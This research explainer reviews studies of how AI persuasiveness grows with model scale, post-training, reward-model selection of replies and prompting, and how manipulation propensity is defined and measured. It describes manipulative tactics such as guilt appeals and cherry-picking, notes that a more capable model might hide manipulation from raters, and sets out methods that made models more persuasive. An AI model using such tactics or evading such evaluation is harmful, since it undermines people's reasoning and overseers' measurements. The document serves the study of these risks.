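# Growth in AI persuasive skill and the risk from a constant tendency to manipulate

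## What persuasion, manipulation and propensity mean, and how they are measured

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system's output to change what a person believes, prefers or does. Most research on it concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can argue a case with many people at once and fit each reply to what the person has just written. Some of this influence is welcome, as when someone asks a chatbot to coach them into exercising. The concern is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning.

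How much harm an AI system can do through manipulation depends on how often it tries to manipulate people and how well its attempts work. These two quantities need not change together. Suppose a model attempts manipulation in one conversation in a thousand, and its successor does so at the same rate but is much better at persuading. Each attempt then has a larger effect on the person, so the harm can grow even though the tendency to manipulate has not changed. How far this reasoning holds depends on what counts as an attempt and on what experiments on persuasive skill measure.

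### Where persuasion shades into manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, proposed a taxonomy that later work has used. They distinguish persuasion from other kinds of influence, such as coercion, which works through threats, and exploitation, which works through unfair advantage. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the target could, at least in theory, resist. It includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

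On this definition, a model's output is rationally persuasive when it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to have the same result, but by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Without that last condition, ordinary writing could count as manipulative, because people rely on mental shortcuts all the time and any text has to put something first. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a message that uses guilt to extract a donation may contain no false statements.

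Selective use of true facts can be hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. For example, a chatbot might recommend a food supplement by citing three trials that found a benefit and leaving out two that found none. Every sentence is true and the reader can inspect the evidence cited, but still comes away with the wrong picture. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking under a mechanism they rate as having an intermediate risk of harm, below outright deception and above personalisation. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to distinguish in practice. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) write that there may be "no bright line" where someone uses facts selectively to support a case.

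Persuasion experiments typically instruct a model to argue one side of a question, so they measure the combined effect of all the techniques the model uses, manipulative or not. A large effect achieved mainly with facts is weak evidence that the same model would be equally persuasive using guilt or false urgency.

The definitions also depend on intent, which is hard to ascribe to software. A language model that states a falsehood may only have produced a plausible error. Jones and Bergen therefore define "strategic deception" by behaviour, reserving the term for systems that can give true answers when instructions or rewards favour them and that give misleading answers when those are rewarded more. Saying that a model "tries" to manipulate is likewise shorthand for what its output contains and how that output changes with instructions and training. It implies nothing about an inner wish.

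### Skill and propensity

Persuasive skill is the size of the effect a system can produce when it tries, and propensity is its tendency to try. The post *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work in progress from early 2024, defines propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another, a definition taken from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. For example, a chatbot that normally refuses to write abusive text, but writes it when a user's prompt defeats its safeguards, has the capability but a low propensity to use it.

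A model's persuasive skill can rise because its developer makes it larger or trains it differently. Studies that try to separate these causes often use three technical terms. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose known parameter counts ranged from half a billion to 405 billion. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers who want one measure of scale often estimate the "effective compute" of pre-training, the first and largest training run, because it reflects both the parameter count and the amount of training text. Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to hold a conversation.

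Experimenters test a model's persuasive skill by telling it to persuade people and measuring the effect on them, but they test its propensity to manipulate by examining what it writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures propensity as the share of responses that contain at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt. A second language model judged which responses contained a cue, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ratings. They calculated separate rates for a prompt that told the model to use the cues and for a prompt that only gave it a hidden goal. A manipulation rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and it means very little unless those instructions are reported with it.

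The measured rate also depends on whether responses or conversations are counted. If 5% of responses contain a cue and each conversation has six responses, the share of conversations with at least one cue could be anywhere from 5% (if every response in the affected conversations contains a cue) to 30% (if no conversation has more than one response with a cue).

A harder problem is that a propensity score can change when the propensity has not. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* gives the example of a model whose tendency to answer honestly stays constant while its knowledge grows. A test that counts true answers will still show improvement. According to the post, a harmlessness score could move either way, because a more capable model would be more effective at doing harm and also better at concealing it. Similarly, a falling count of manipulative cues might mean that a model manipulates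 less, or that it has moved to tactics the raters do not recognise.

Skill and propensity also connect to different harms. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation harms the process because it interferes with a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well. Rational persuasion does not harm the process, but its outcome can still be bad. For example, someone may have excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They introduce the second measure as "persuasive efficacy" because the conversations may contain ordinary persuasion as well as manipulative cues. The measure,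 which they also call "manipulative efficacy" elsewhere in the paper, does not separate the effects of the two.

On this account, a model that manipulates at a constant rate causes the same amount of process harm per conversation however skilled it becomes, but its outcome harm grows with skill. The difference matters legally because Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting the practices it covers only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A practice could therefore, in principle, become prohibited merely because it had become more effective.

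### How a persuasion experiment works

The three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues shared a design and had 76,977 participants in total, which makes them among the largest in the field. Participants were adults in the United Kingdom recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each passed a short writing test and received a random political issue. They rated their agreement with a position on that issue by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. They were then assigned at random to different groups. Most talked with a language model instructed to argue for the position, for two to ten exchanges. Some instead read a single persuasive message that they could not reply to, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

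The persuasive effect is the difference between the average second ratings of the two groups:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

One percentage point (pp) is one step on the 0–100 scale, so if the control group averages 50 and the treated group averages 56, the effect is 6 pp.

Comparing each person's rating before and after can count changes that the persuader didn't cause. Suppose both groups averaged 48 at the start. The treated group has then gained 8 points, but the control group has gained 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering a question a second time prompts people to think again. The persuader therefore accounts for only the other 6 points. Random assignment justifies this subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including traits that nobody measured.

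Researchers usually fit a statistical model that predicts the second rating from the first rating and the person's group, and report the part that the group accounts for. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise without changing what the effect means, because people's ratings differ from one another far more than a short conversation changes them. Researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has not clearly shown an effect in either direction.

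### What an effect of 6 points can hide

An effect of 6 pp means that the average among treated people is six points higher than it would otherwise have been, not that 6% of them changed their minds. In a group of a hundred, the same average effect could occur if all hundred moved six points, or if ten moved sixty points and ninety stayed where they were. It could also occur if forty moved twenty points towards the model's position, ten moved twenty points away from it, and the rest did not move.

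If a hundred people all move from 20 to 26 in their support for a candidate, they remain opponents, and the election would come out as before. If ten of them move from 20 to 80 and the rest stay at 20, ten votes may change. The average shift is six points in both cases, so a careful study reports something besides the average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of initial opponents who became supporters, which was 48% after a conversation with an AI system and 24–34% after one with a human persuader. For donations out of a £1 bonus, where one percentage point equals an average of one penny per person, the paper separates the share of people who gave anything from the amount each donor gave.

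Percentages create a second ambiguity. A rise in the persuasive effect from 6 to 9 percentage points can be described as a gain of 3 percentage points or of 50%. Both are correct, but the 50% figure sounds much larger.

People's initial views also affect how much persuasion a study can measure. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point agreement scale can move up by only five points, so even a skilled persuader will look weak with a sympathetic audience. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support for the first set of conversations in *Levers*. An average over a whole sample can also understate the change among people who disagreed at the outset, who had the most room to move.

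Participants normally give the second rating minutes after the conversation, and their answer may be different a month later. Some teams recontact participants to see how much of the shift remains. Immediate and delayed effects are separate quantities, even when both are in percentage points.

### Control groups, and why effects do not transfer between studies

The measured effect depends on what the control group did, which varies between studies. In *Levers* the control group had no persuasive conversation, which comes close to comparing the model's arguments with no message at all. In the study of expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of chatting with a machine for several minutes. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group turn over information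 cards that argued for one side. Their comparison measures how much a conversation with a model adds to reading a one-sided case, which is a reasonable but tougher test.

Suppose a model's audience ends at an average of 56. The model's effect is 6 pp against a control group that had no conversation and averages 50, 5 pp against a group that had a neutral chat and averages 51, and 2 pp against a group that read cards and averages 54. The model's skill is the same in all three cases. This may explain why the model's measured advantage was small in the health part of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, where the cards were unusually persuasive.

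The same study reports odds ratios, which cannot be converted to percentage points without more information. The odds here are the number of people who cross to the other side of the scale divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 people in the control group cross, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If a third of the treated group crosses, the odds are 0.5, so the odds ratio is 2 and the difference between the shares who crossed is 13 percentage points. The odds ratio is also 2 when the shares are one half and two thirds, but the difference is then 17 points. Neither the odds ratio nor the percentage-point difference measures how far anyone moved, since going from 49 to 51 counts as crossing just as much as going from 10 to 90.

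Studies also differ in their issues, countries, conversation lengths and the instructions they give the model. If one paper reports an effect of 10 pp and another reports 7 pp, we therefore can't conclude that the first model is more persuasive unless the designs match. Comparisons within one experiment are much safer, because participants were randomly assigned to persuaders and answered the same questions. These comparisons can even be calculated without the control group. For example, to compare conversations with static messages, Hackenburg and colleagues subtracted the average final rating of one group from that of the other.

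## How much persuasiveness a larger model adds

Developers have improved language models partly by making them larger, so one way to forecast persuasive skill is to measure how it grows with size. The rate of growth also affects who can own a highly persuasive system. If skill rises steeply with size, the most persuasive models will belong to the few companies that can afford the largest ones, but if it rises slowly, a small model that runs on a laptop may persuade nearly as well.

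Overlapping teams of researchers have measured how persuasiveness changes with model size in two large experiments, one with single written messages and one with conversations. Larger models were more persuasive in both, but each further point of persuasive effect required multiplying the model's size, which gets more expensive every time.

### Single messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran an experiment with 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. They first reported it in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), a preprint released before peer review. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), added analyses of the same data and softened some of the conclusions.

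The researchers compared 24 models, 22 of which were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain them. These 22 ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters and belonged to five families, each a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar designs and training text. Comparing models within a family therefore comes close to isolating the effect of size. The researchers also post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. The other two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which were among the most capable available at the time. Their developers have not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each as a cautious lower bound.

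Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, for example that the country should abolish the electoral college. There were 720 messages in total. Each participant received one issue at random. Then 75% read a message from one of the models, 5% read a message by a human author, and 20% read nothing and served as the control group. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

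A model of average size in the sample, which was 37.9 billion parameters, shifted opinion by 5.77 pp (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The effect rose with the natural logarithm of the parameter count, by 1.26 pp per unit (0.65 to 1.87). The natural logarithm of a number goes up by one each time the number grows by a factor of about 2.72, so the expected advantage of a larger model over a smaller one depends only on the ratio of their sizes:

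$$\text{gain in pp} = 1.26 \times \ln\left(\frac{N_{\text{larger}}}{N_{\text{smaller}}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 pp. A tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.30, or about 2.9 pp, with a range of 1.5 to 4.3 pp based on the confidence interval for the slope. Returns diminish because going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds the same 2.9 pp as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, but requires adding ten times as many parameters.

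The benefit of size also varied between issues. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues, so if the slopes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them would be between 0.4 and 2.1. The messages' effect and the difference made by model size were both small on affirmative action and larger on veterans' healthcare. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a larger model could be increasing the effect by the same percentage on every issue, which would add more points where people are easier to persuade.

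### Why a small model seemed to keep up

The formula gives a gap of 4.7 percentage points between models of 7 billion and 300 billion parameters. But when Hackenburg and colleagues compared individual models with Claude 3 Opus, they found no statistically significant difference between it and Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large.) They cite this comparison in support of diminishing returns, and describe the largest models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or less. The gap predicted by the formula is large, however, since 4.7 points is most of the 5.77 points that an average model achieved. If the real gap is negligible, the curve is too steep over that range.

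Some of the mismatch probably comes from the small number of people who read each small model's messages. The researchers split the readers of AI messages evenly among four size groups, and 14 of the 24 models were in the small group. This implies that only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, against about 2,400 for each commercial model. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, the confidence interval for the difference between Qwen1.5-7B and a commercial model would extend about 3.4 points in either direction, even before accounting for random variation in the 30 messages each model wrote. An experiment this imprecise would miss a true gap of 3 points more often than not, and a gap of 4.7 points about one time in five. The comparison therefore can't establish that the two models were equally persuasive.

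Qwen1.5-7B is also a selected example. With 24 estimates this noisy, a few small models are likely to land near the top by chance, and those are the ones people notice. Some models may also be better than their size suggests. The estimated standard deviation of true effects around the fitted line is about 1 pp. If Qwen1.5-7B sits one point above the line and Claude 3 Opus one point below it, the true gap is 2.7 pp instead of 4.7. The slope is better evidence about the general effect of size than any single pair because it draws on all the models.

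However, the slope may overstate the gains among large models, because one straight line is fitted to models ranging from 70 million to 300 billion parameters. The smallest models often wrote poor messages, and persuasiveness may climb quickly until a model can write competently and slowly after that. Hackenburg and colleagues tested for this by adding curved terms to the equation, which did not significantly improve the fit. In the journal version, they also repeated the main analysis without the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages readers were much more likely to identify as written by AI, and still found that persuasiveness rose with size.

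The estimate also depends on the assumed size of the commercial models, which have around 1.7 trillion parameters according to unconfirmed reports. If those reports are right, the same persuasive effect required a much larger increase in size than the main analysis assumes, and the returns diminish faster than it suggests.

### Where the claim of a ceiling comes from

The fitted line is logarithmic, so it has no upper limit. On that line, a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by 2.9 points, and a model with 30 trillion would add another 2.9. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the preprint of an "imminent ceiling" on how persuasive larger models could become with static messages. They recognised that slow growth alone did not establish a ceiling, because future models might make more use of whatever had made the larger models persuasive. The case for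 a ceiling therefore depended on finding out why larger models had done better.

The researchers scored every message on its length, vocabulary, readability, and use of moral and emotional language. They also gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being mostly in correct English, addressing the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers rated 200 messages by hand and agreed 96.8% of the time. GPT-4 then matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set.

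Task completion was the only one of these features that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated effect on readers, while persuasiveness rose sharply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher on task completion. When the researchers included this score in their main analysis, the association between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

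A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that any competent message on the intended side of the issue moves readers by 8 points and any other message does nothing. A small model that gets six out of ten messages right has an average effect of 4.8 points. A large model that gets all ten right has an average effect of 8 points, although none of its messages is more persuasive than the small model's good ones. Making the model larger still cannot help, because it already gets every message right. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score of 3.

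This explanation is plausible for the very small models, but the evidence that it accounts for the whole effect of size is fairly weak. The researchers did not preregister the analysis before seeing the data. They also could not assign task completion at random, so the score may stand in for something else that improves with size, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Size and the score rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 24 models. Size may still have an effect of its own, even though its effect was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

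The score is also very coarse. A dull essay and a brilliant one both receive 3 points if they are legible, stay on topic and argue the right side. A model that reaches the maximum can do the assignment, but it might still be able to do it better.

For the journal version, the team added a more direct test of whether the curve flattens. They fitted five curves to readers' opinions, three that level off at an upper limit and two that keep rising, and compared their fit in two ways. The first was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as a curve matches the data more closely and rises with the curve's complexity, so lower is better. For the second, they left out one language model at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how far it missed the average opinion among the omitted model's readers.

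| Curve | Has an upper limit | AIC above the best curve | Average prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | No | 9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, had the best fit by AIC. Its advantage over the logarithm looks substantial by that measure, but its prediction error was only slightly lower, at 1.40 points against 1.47. The AIC comparison probably exaggerates the difference because it treats roughly 19,500 readers as independent evidence about the curve, though they read the work of only 24 models. These fits were also exploratory, but the case for the S-shaped curves is stronger if the commercial models really have 1.7 trillion parameters.

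The log-logistic and power-law curves are nearly indistinguishable on the available data, but their forecasts differ by up to a factor of four when extended a hundredfold beyond it. With the log-logistic curve, a model of 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one of 300 billion, and a model of 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. With a power law, the gain at 30 trillion could be as much as 5 pp.

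The journal version's conclusions reflect this uncertainty. Its title no longer includes "log scaling law". Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, but they now call it a "potential mediator". They also write that "we may soon reach an effective ceiling", which they estimate at about 12 percentage points. They limit this claim to single political messages from models that were not trained specifically to persuade and have no information about the reader, and they add that a model trained for persuasion might exceed the ceiling.

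### Conversations with 17 models

A 200-word message may also be too short to reveal a large model's full persuasiveness. *Levers*, a set of three UK studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, measured the effect of conversations. These lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee. A single message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation moved it 2.9 pp further. A single message from the larger GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and a conversation added 3.6 pp. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

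The study's total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once. It is the sum of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants in three studies, and some people took part in more than one. The preprint and the accepted manuscript both call them all "participants", but the manuscript's supplement adds that there were 42,357 unique individuals, based on their Prolific accounts. This does not bias the comparisons within each study, which still rest on random assignment. But the evidence comes from a smaller group of people than the total implies, and many of those in the later studies had already argued about politics with a chatbot for the same researchers.

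The team measured scale by effective compute instead of parameter count. For open models, the values they list equal six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. By this measure, Meta's Llama3-8B is more than twice the size of Qwen1.5-14B, even though it has fewer parameters, because it trained on almost four times as much text. For commercial models such as GPT-4o, the team used outside estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI.

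The scale analysis covered 17 models that had not been trained specifically for persuasion. They ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B to xAI's Grok-3, which used an estimated compute about 64,000 times as large. For each model, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the persuasive effect relative to the control group in the same study, averaged over eight persuasion prompts. They then fitted a line relating these effects to the base-10 logarithm of compute. Across all models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). They had preregistered this analysis.

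They also tried a flexible curve that could bend to follow the data, but it predicted no better than the straight line. The conversations therefore show no sign of the flattening that the log-logistic curve showed for single messages, although slight flattening would be hard to detect with so few models.

The team then looked separately at the open models they had post-trained identically, on 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. Among these, persuasiveness rose 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute (1.42 to 2.25). They had not preregistered this split, but it is the clearest evidence in either experiment that scale itself adds persuasiveness, because differences in post-training cannot explain the result. The largest of these models had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, which corresponds to a gain of nearly 7 pp. The larger models also made a greater share of accurate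 claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation might benefit more from scale than static messages do. The shapes of the two curves support this better than their slopes do, since the gains for messages may level off among the largest models and those for conversations showed no sign of doing so. The single-message experiment found a gain of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, which meant roughly a tenfold increase in compute because models in the same family mostly trained on similar amounts of text. On that basis, the slope was steeper for messages than for conversations, though the confidence intervals overlap. The message experiment also included much smaller models, and learning to write a coherent argument may account for a good part of its slope.

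### Two versions of GPT-4o

Among models that their own developers had post-trained, the slope was only 0.32 pp per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes zero, the 1.59 pp from the pooled analysis and the 1.83 pp from the models with identical post-training, so the result doesn't prove that scale stops adding persuasiveness for the most advanced models. A direct test did find a difference of 1.39 pp per tenfold increase between the two groups of models, but its interval, from 0.11 to 2.72, barely excluded zero.

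In this group, scale and post-training vary together. Each company uses its own post-training methods and keeps most of them secret, so if a larger model is less persuasive than a smaller one, outsiders cannot tell whether its size made no difference or its post-training made it less persuasive. The third study in *Levers* included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, for which the researchers assumed the same pre-training compute. The table gives the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in that study. The last column gives the effect expected from the pooled slope of 1.59 pp if each model differed from the August version only in scale.

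| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-4o | Measured effect (pp) | Effect expected from scale alone (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 | 9.80 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 | 10.35 |

The newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive of the four, ahead of two models with several times its estimated compute. In a head-to-head comparison, it was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the older version, slightly more than the difference between their figures in the table. From scale alone, we would expect a spread of less than 2 pp across all four models. When post-training can change a model's persuasiveness by 3.5 pp, a trend line fitted to a handful of developers' models is very weak evidence about the effect of scale.

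Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training may matter more than scale for the persuasiveness of the most advanced models. From a baseline of 10.6 percentage points, their pooled line predicts a gain of 1.59 points for a model with ten times the compute of current frontier models and 3.19 points for one with a hundred times. Both gains are smaller than the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

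This comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets the study's largest gain from developers' post-training against an average gain from scale. Another pair of versions might have differed by much less. In the pilot for the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-2-7B with different general-purpose post-training, including Meta's own, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. With only 2,325 participants, the pilot could easily have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that changing the post-training does not always change persuasiveness much. The comparison also assumes that the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it made them. Still, the estimated pre-training compute cannot account for the gain, whatever OpenAI changed.

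### From gains per unit of compute to gains per year

Diminishing returns may suggest that progress in persuasion will fade away, but this depends on what one measures the returns against. The gain from each additional unit of compute shrinks as models grow. If developers multiply compute by the same factor every year, however, the logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and so does the predicted persuasive effect:

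$$\text{gain per year in pp} = 1.59 \times \log_{10}(g)$$

Here $g$ is the factor by which training compute grows in a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, the base-10 logarithm of $g$ is 0.70 and the gain is about 1.1 pp a year. After three years, a model with 125 times the compute would be about 3.3 pp more persuasive. Each gain of 1.1 pp requires five times as much added compute as the one before. If the starting model used one unit of compute, the first gain requires four more units and the third requires another 100. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would fall to about 0.5 pp a year.

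Still assuming fivefold growth, the interval around the pooled slope gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.5 pp a year around the 1.1 pp estimate. The slope for models with identical post-training would give 1.3 pp. The slope for developers' own models, which are the ones most people use, would give only 0.2 pp, with a range from a loss of 0.8 pp to a gain of 1.3 pp.

All of these figures hold only if the straight line continues beyond the largest models in the study, which included several of the most advanced models of May 2025. If the line levels off, the yearly gains will shrink. The figures also depend on developers continuing to multiply compute, which Hackenburg and colleagues regard as uncertain. Finally, they apply to paid participants in conversations about politics, and people outside a survey might end such conversations much sooner.

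The calculation could also be too low. Compute here counts only the operations in pre-training, so the calculation misses improvements that let a developer train a better model with the same number of operations. It also assumes that post-training stays the same, but developers change it. GPT-4o gained about three times the illustrative yearly amount in less than eight months, with no increase in its estimated pre-training compute.

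## Training and prompting a model to persuade

GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive without any apparent increase in size, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. In the same set of studies, Hackenburg and colleagues held the model's size fixed while they trained some models specifically to persuade, varied the instructions, and gave some models information about the person they were talking to.

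### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

The most successful training method used a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o for this using 56,283 conversations from their first study, which had measured each participant's opinion before and after the conversation. The model learned to read a conversation up to a given point and predict the change in opinion. In the later studies, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

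This procedure doesn't alter the persuading model. It selects among replies that the model might have sent anyway, so the gain depends on how much those replies differ. If the persuasiveness of the candidates follows a bell curve, the chosen reply beats a randomly chosen one by an average of

$$\text{gain} = r \times m_k \times \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' persuasiveness, $r$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and that persuasiveness, and $m_k$ is how many standard deviations the best of $k$ candidates typically lies above the average. $m_k$ rises only from 1.63 for 12 candidates to 1.87 for 20, so writing more candidates adds little. If a model writes nearly the same reply every time, $\sigma$ is small and the gain is almost zero, however good the reward model is.

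This may explain why the method helped some models much more than others. It added 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to the average effect of two open Llama models, which was 7.3 pp without it. For models post-trained by their developers, it added only 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05) to an average of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their results probably understate what the method can do, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, and candidates from several prompts would vary more.

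The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, using 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. The gain was only 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant. One possible reason is that many of those conversations may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so imitating what the model wrote would help very little.

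The post-training benefit of "as much as 51%" in the paper's abstract is the best case, in which the reward model raised the effect of Llama3.1-8B from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. The average gain was about 32% for the two open models and 6% for developers' models. Still, the best result is slightly above the 8.55 pp that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with roughly 50 times the estimated compute, achieved in the same study without a reward model.

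Fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B on persuasive conversations raised its persuasive effect to only 6.72 percentage points. It reached 8.97 points when a trained version of GPT-4o scored a dozen candidate replies at every turn. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg described this result as evidence that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones, but anyone copying the method would also need access to a large model, or a small reward model that predicts persuasiveness equally well.

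### Eight sets of instructions

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The table compares them with the basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also gives the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third study, which tested the most advanced models.

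| Prompt | What the model should do | Effect relative to basic prompt, all studies (pp) | Same, third study only (pp) | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetoric drawn from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
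| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's core moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Across the studies, the information prompt had an effect of 10.60 pp, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.34 pp. In the first set of conversations, however, which covered only ten issues, the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt.

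Storytelling and deep canvassing may have scored low because they were poorly suited to these conversations, rather than because they are weak in general. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, and people may find it less empathic than a human. Deep canvassing also requires turns for listening, and the conversations averaged only seven turns. The models seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o rated 1,000 conversations for each strategy, the assigned strategy received the highest average score under every prompt, though the researchers did not check these ratings against human ones.

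### Personalisation and conversation

Many people worry that AI systems will persuade by tailoring arguments to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such personalisation added an average of 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp. They tested three methods, and none added more than 1 pp in any study. In the first study, they put the participant's initial rating and written explanation in the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that came with these details and others, such as age, education and party. In the second and third, they also gave the details to the reward model.

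These figures measure the value of knowing about someone in advance. Even without personalisation, the model can respond to what the person writes, so every conversation involves some tailoring. The small gain suggests that the same arguments tend to work on different people, at least for the political issues in these studies.

Conversation made a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues put its advantage over a static message at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. (Judging by the effects they report, the figure for GPT-4o should be about 48%.) After a month, the remaining effects were nearly equal, at 3.17 pp for conversations with GPT-4o and 3.00 pp for the static message. The static message estimate is imprecise (interval 1.5 to 4.5 pp), so conversation may have kept a modest lead. Even so, a comparison made minutes after the conversation does not reliably show which format changes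 more minds in the long run.

### How much the number of claims explains

The information prompt led to the most claims and the most persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, causes much of the persuasive effect. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

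Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few prompts the estimate is imprecise, and its interval runs from negligible (0.09) to almost perfect (0.99).

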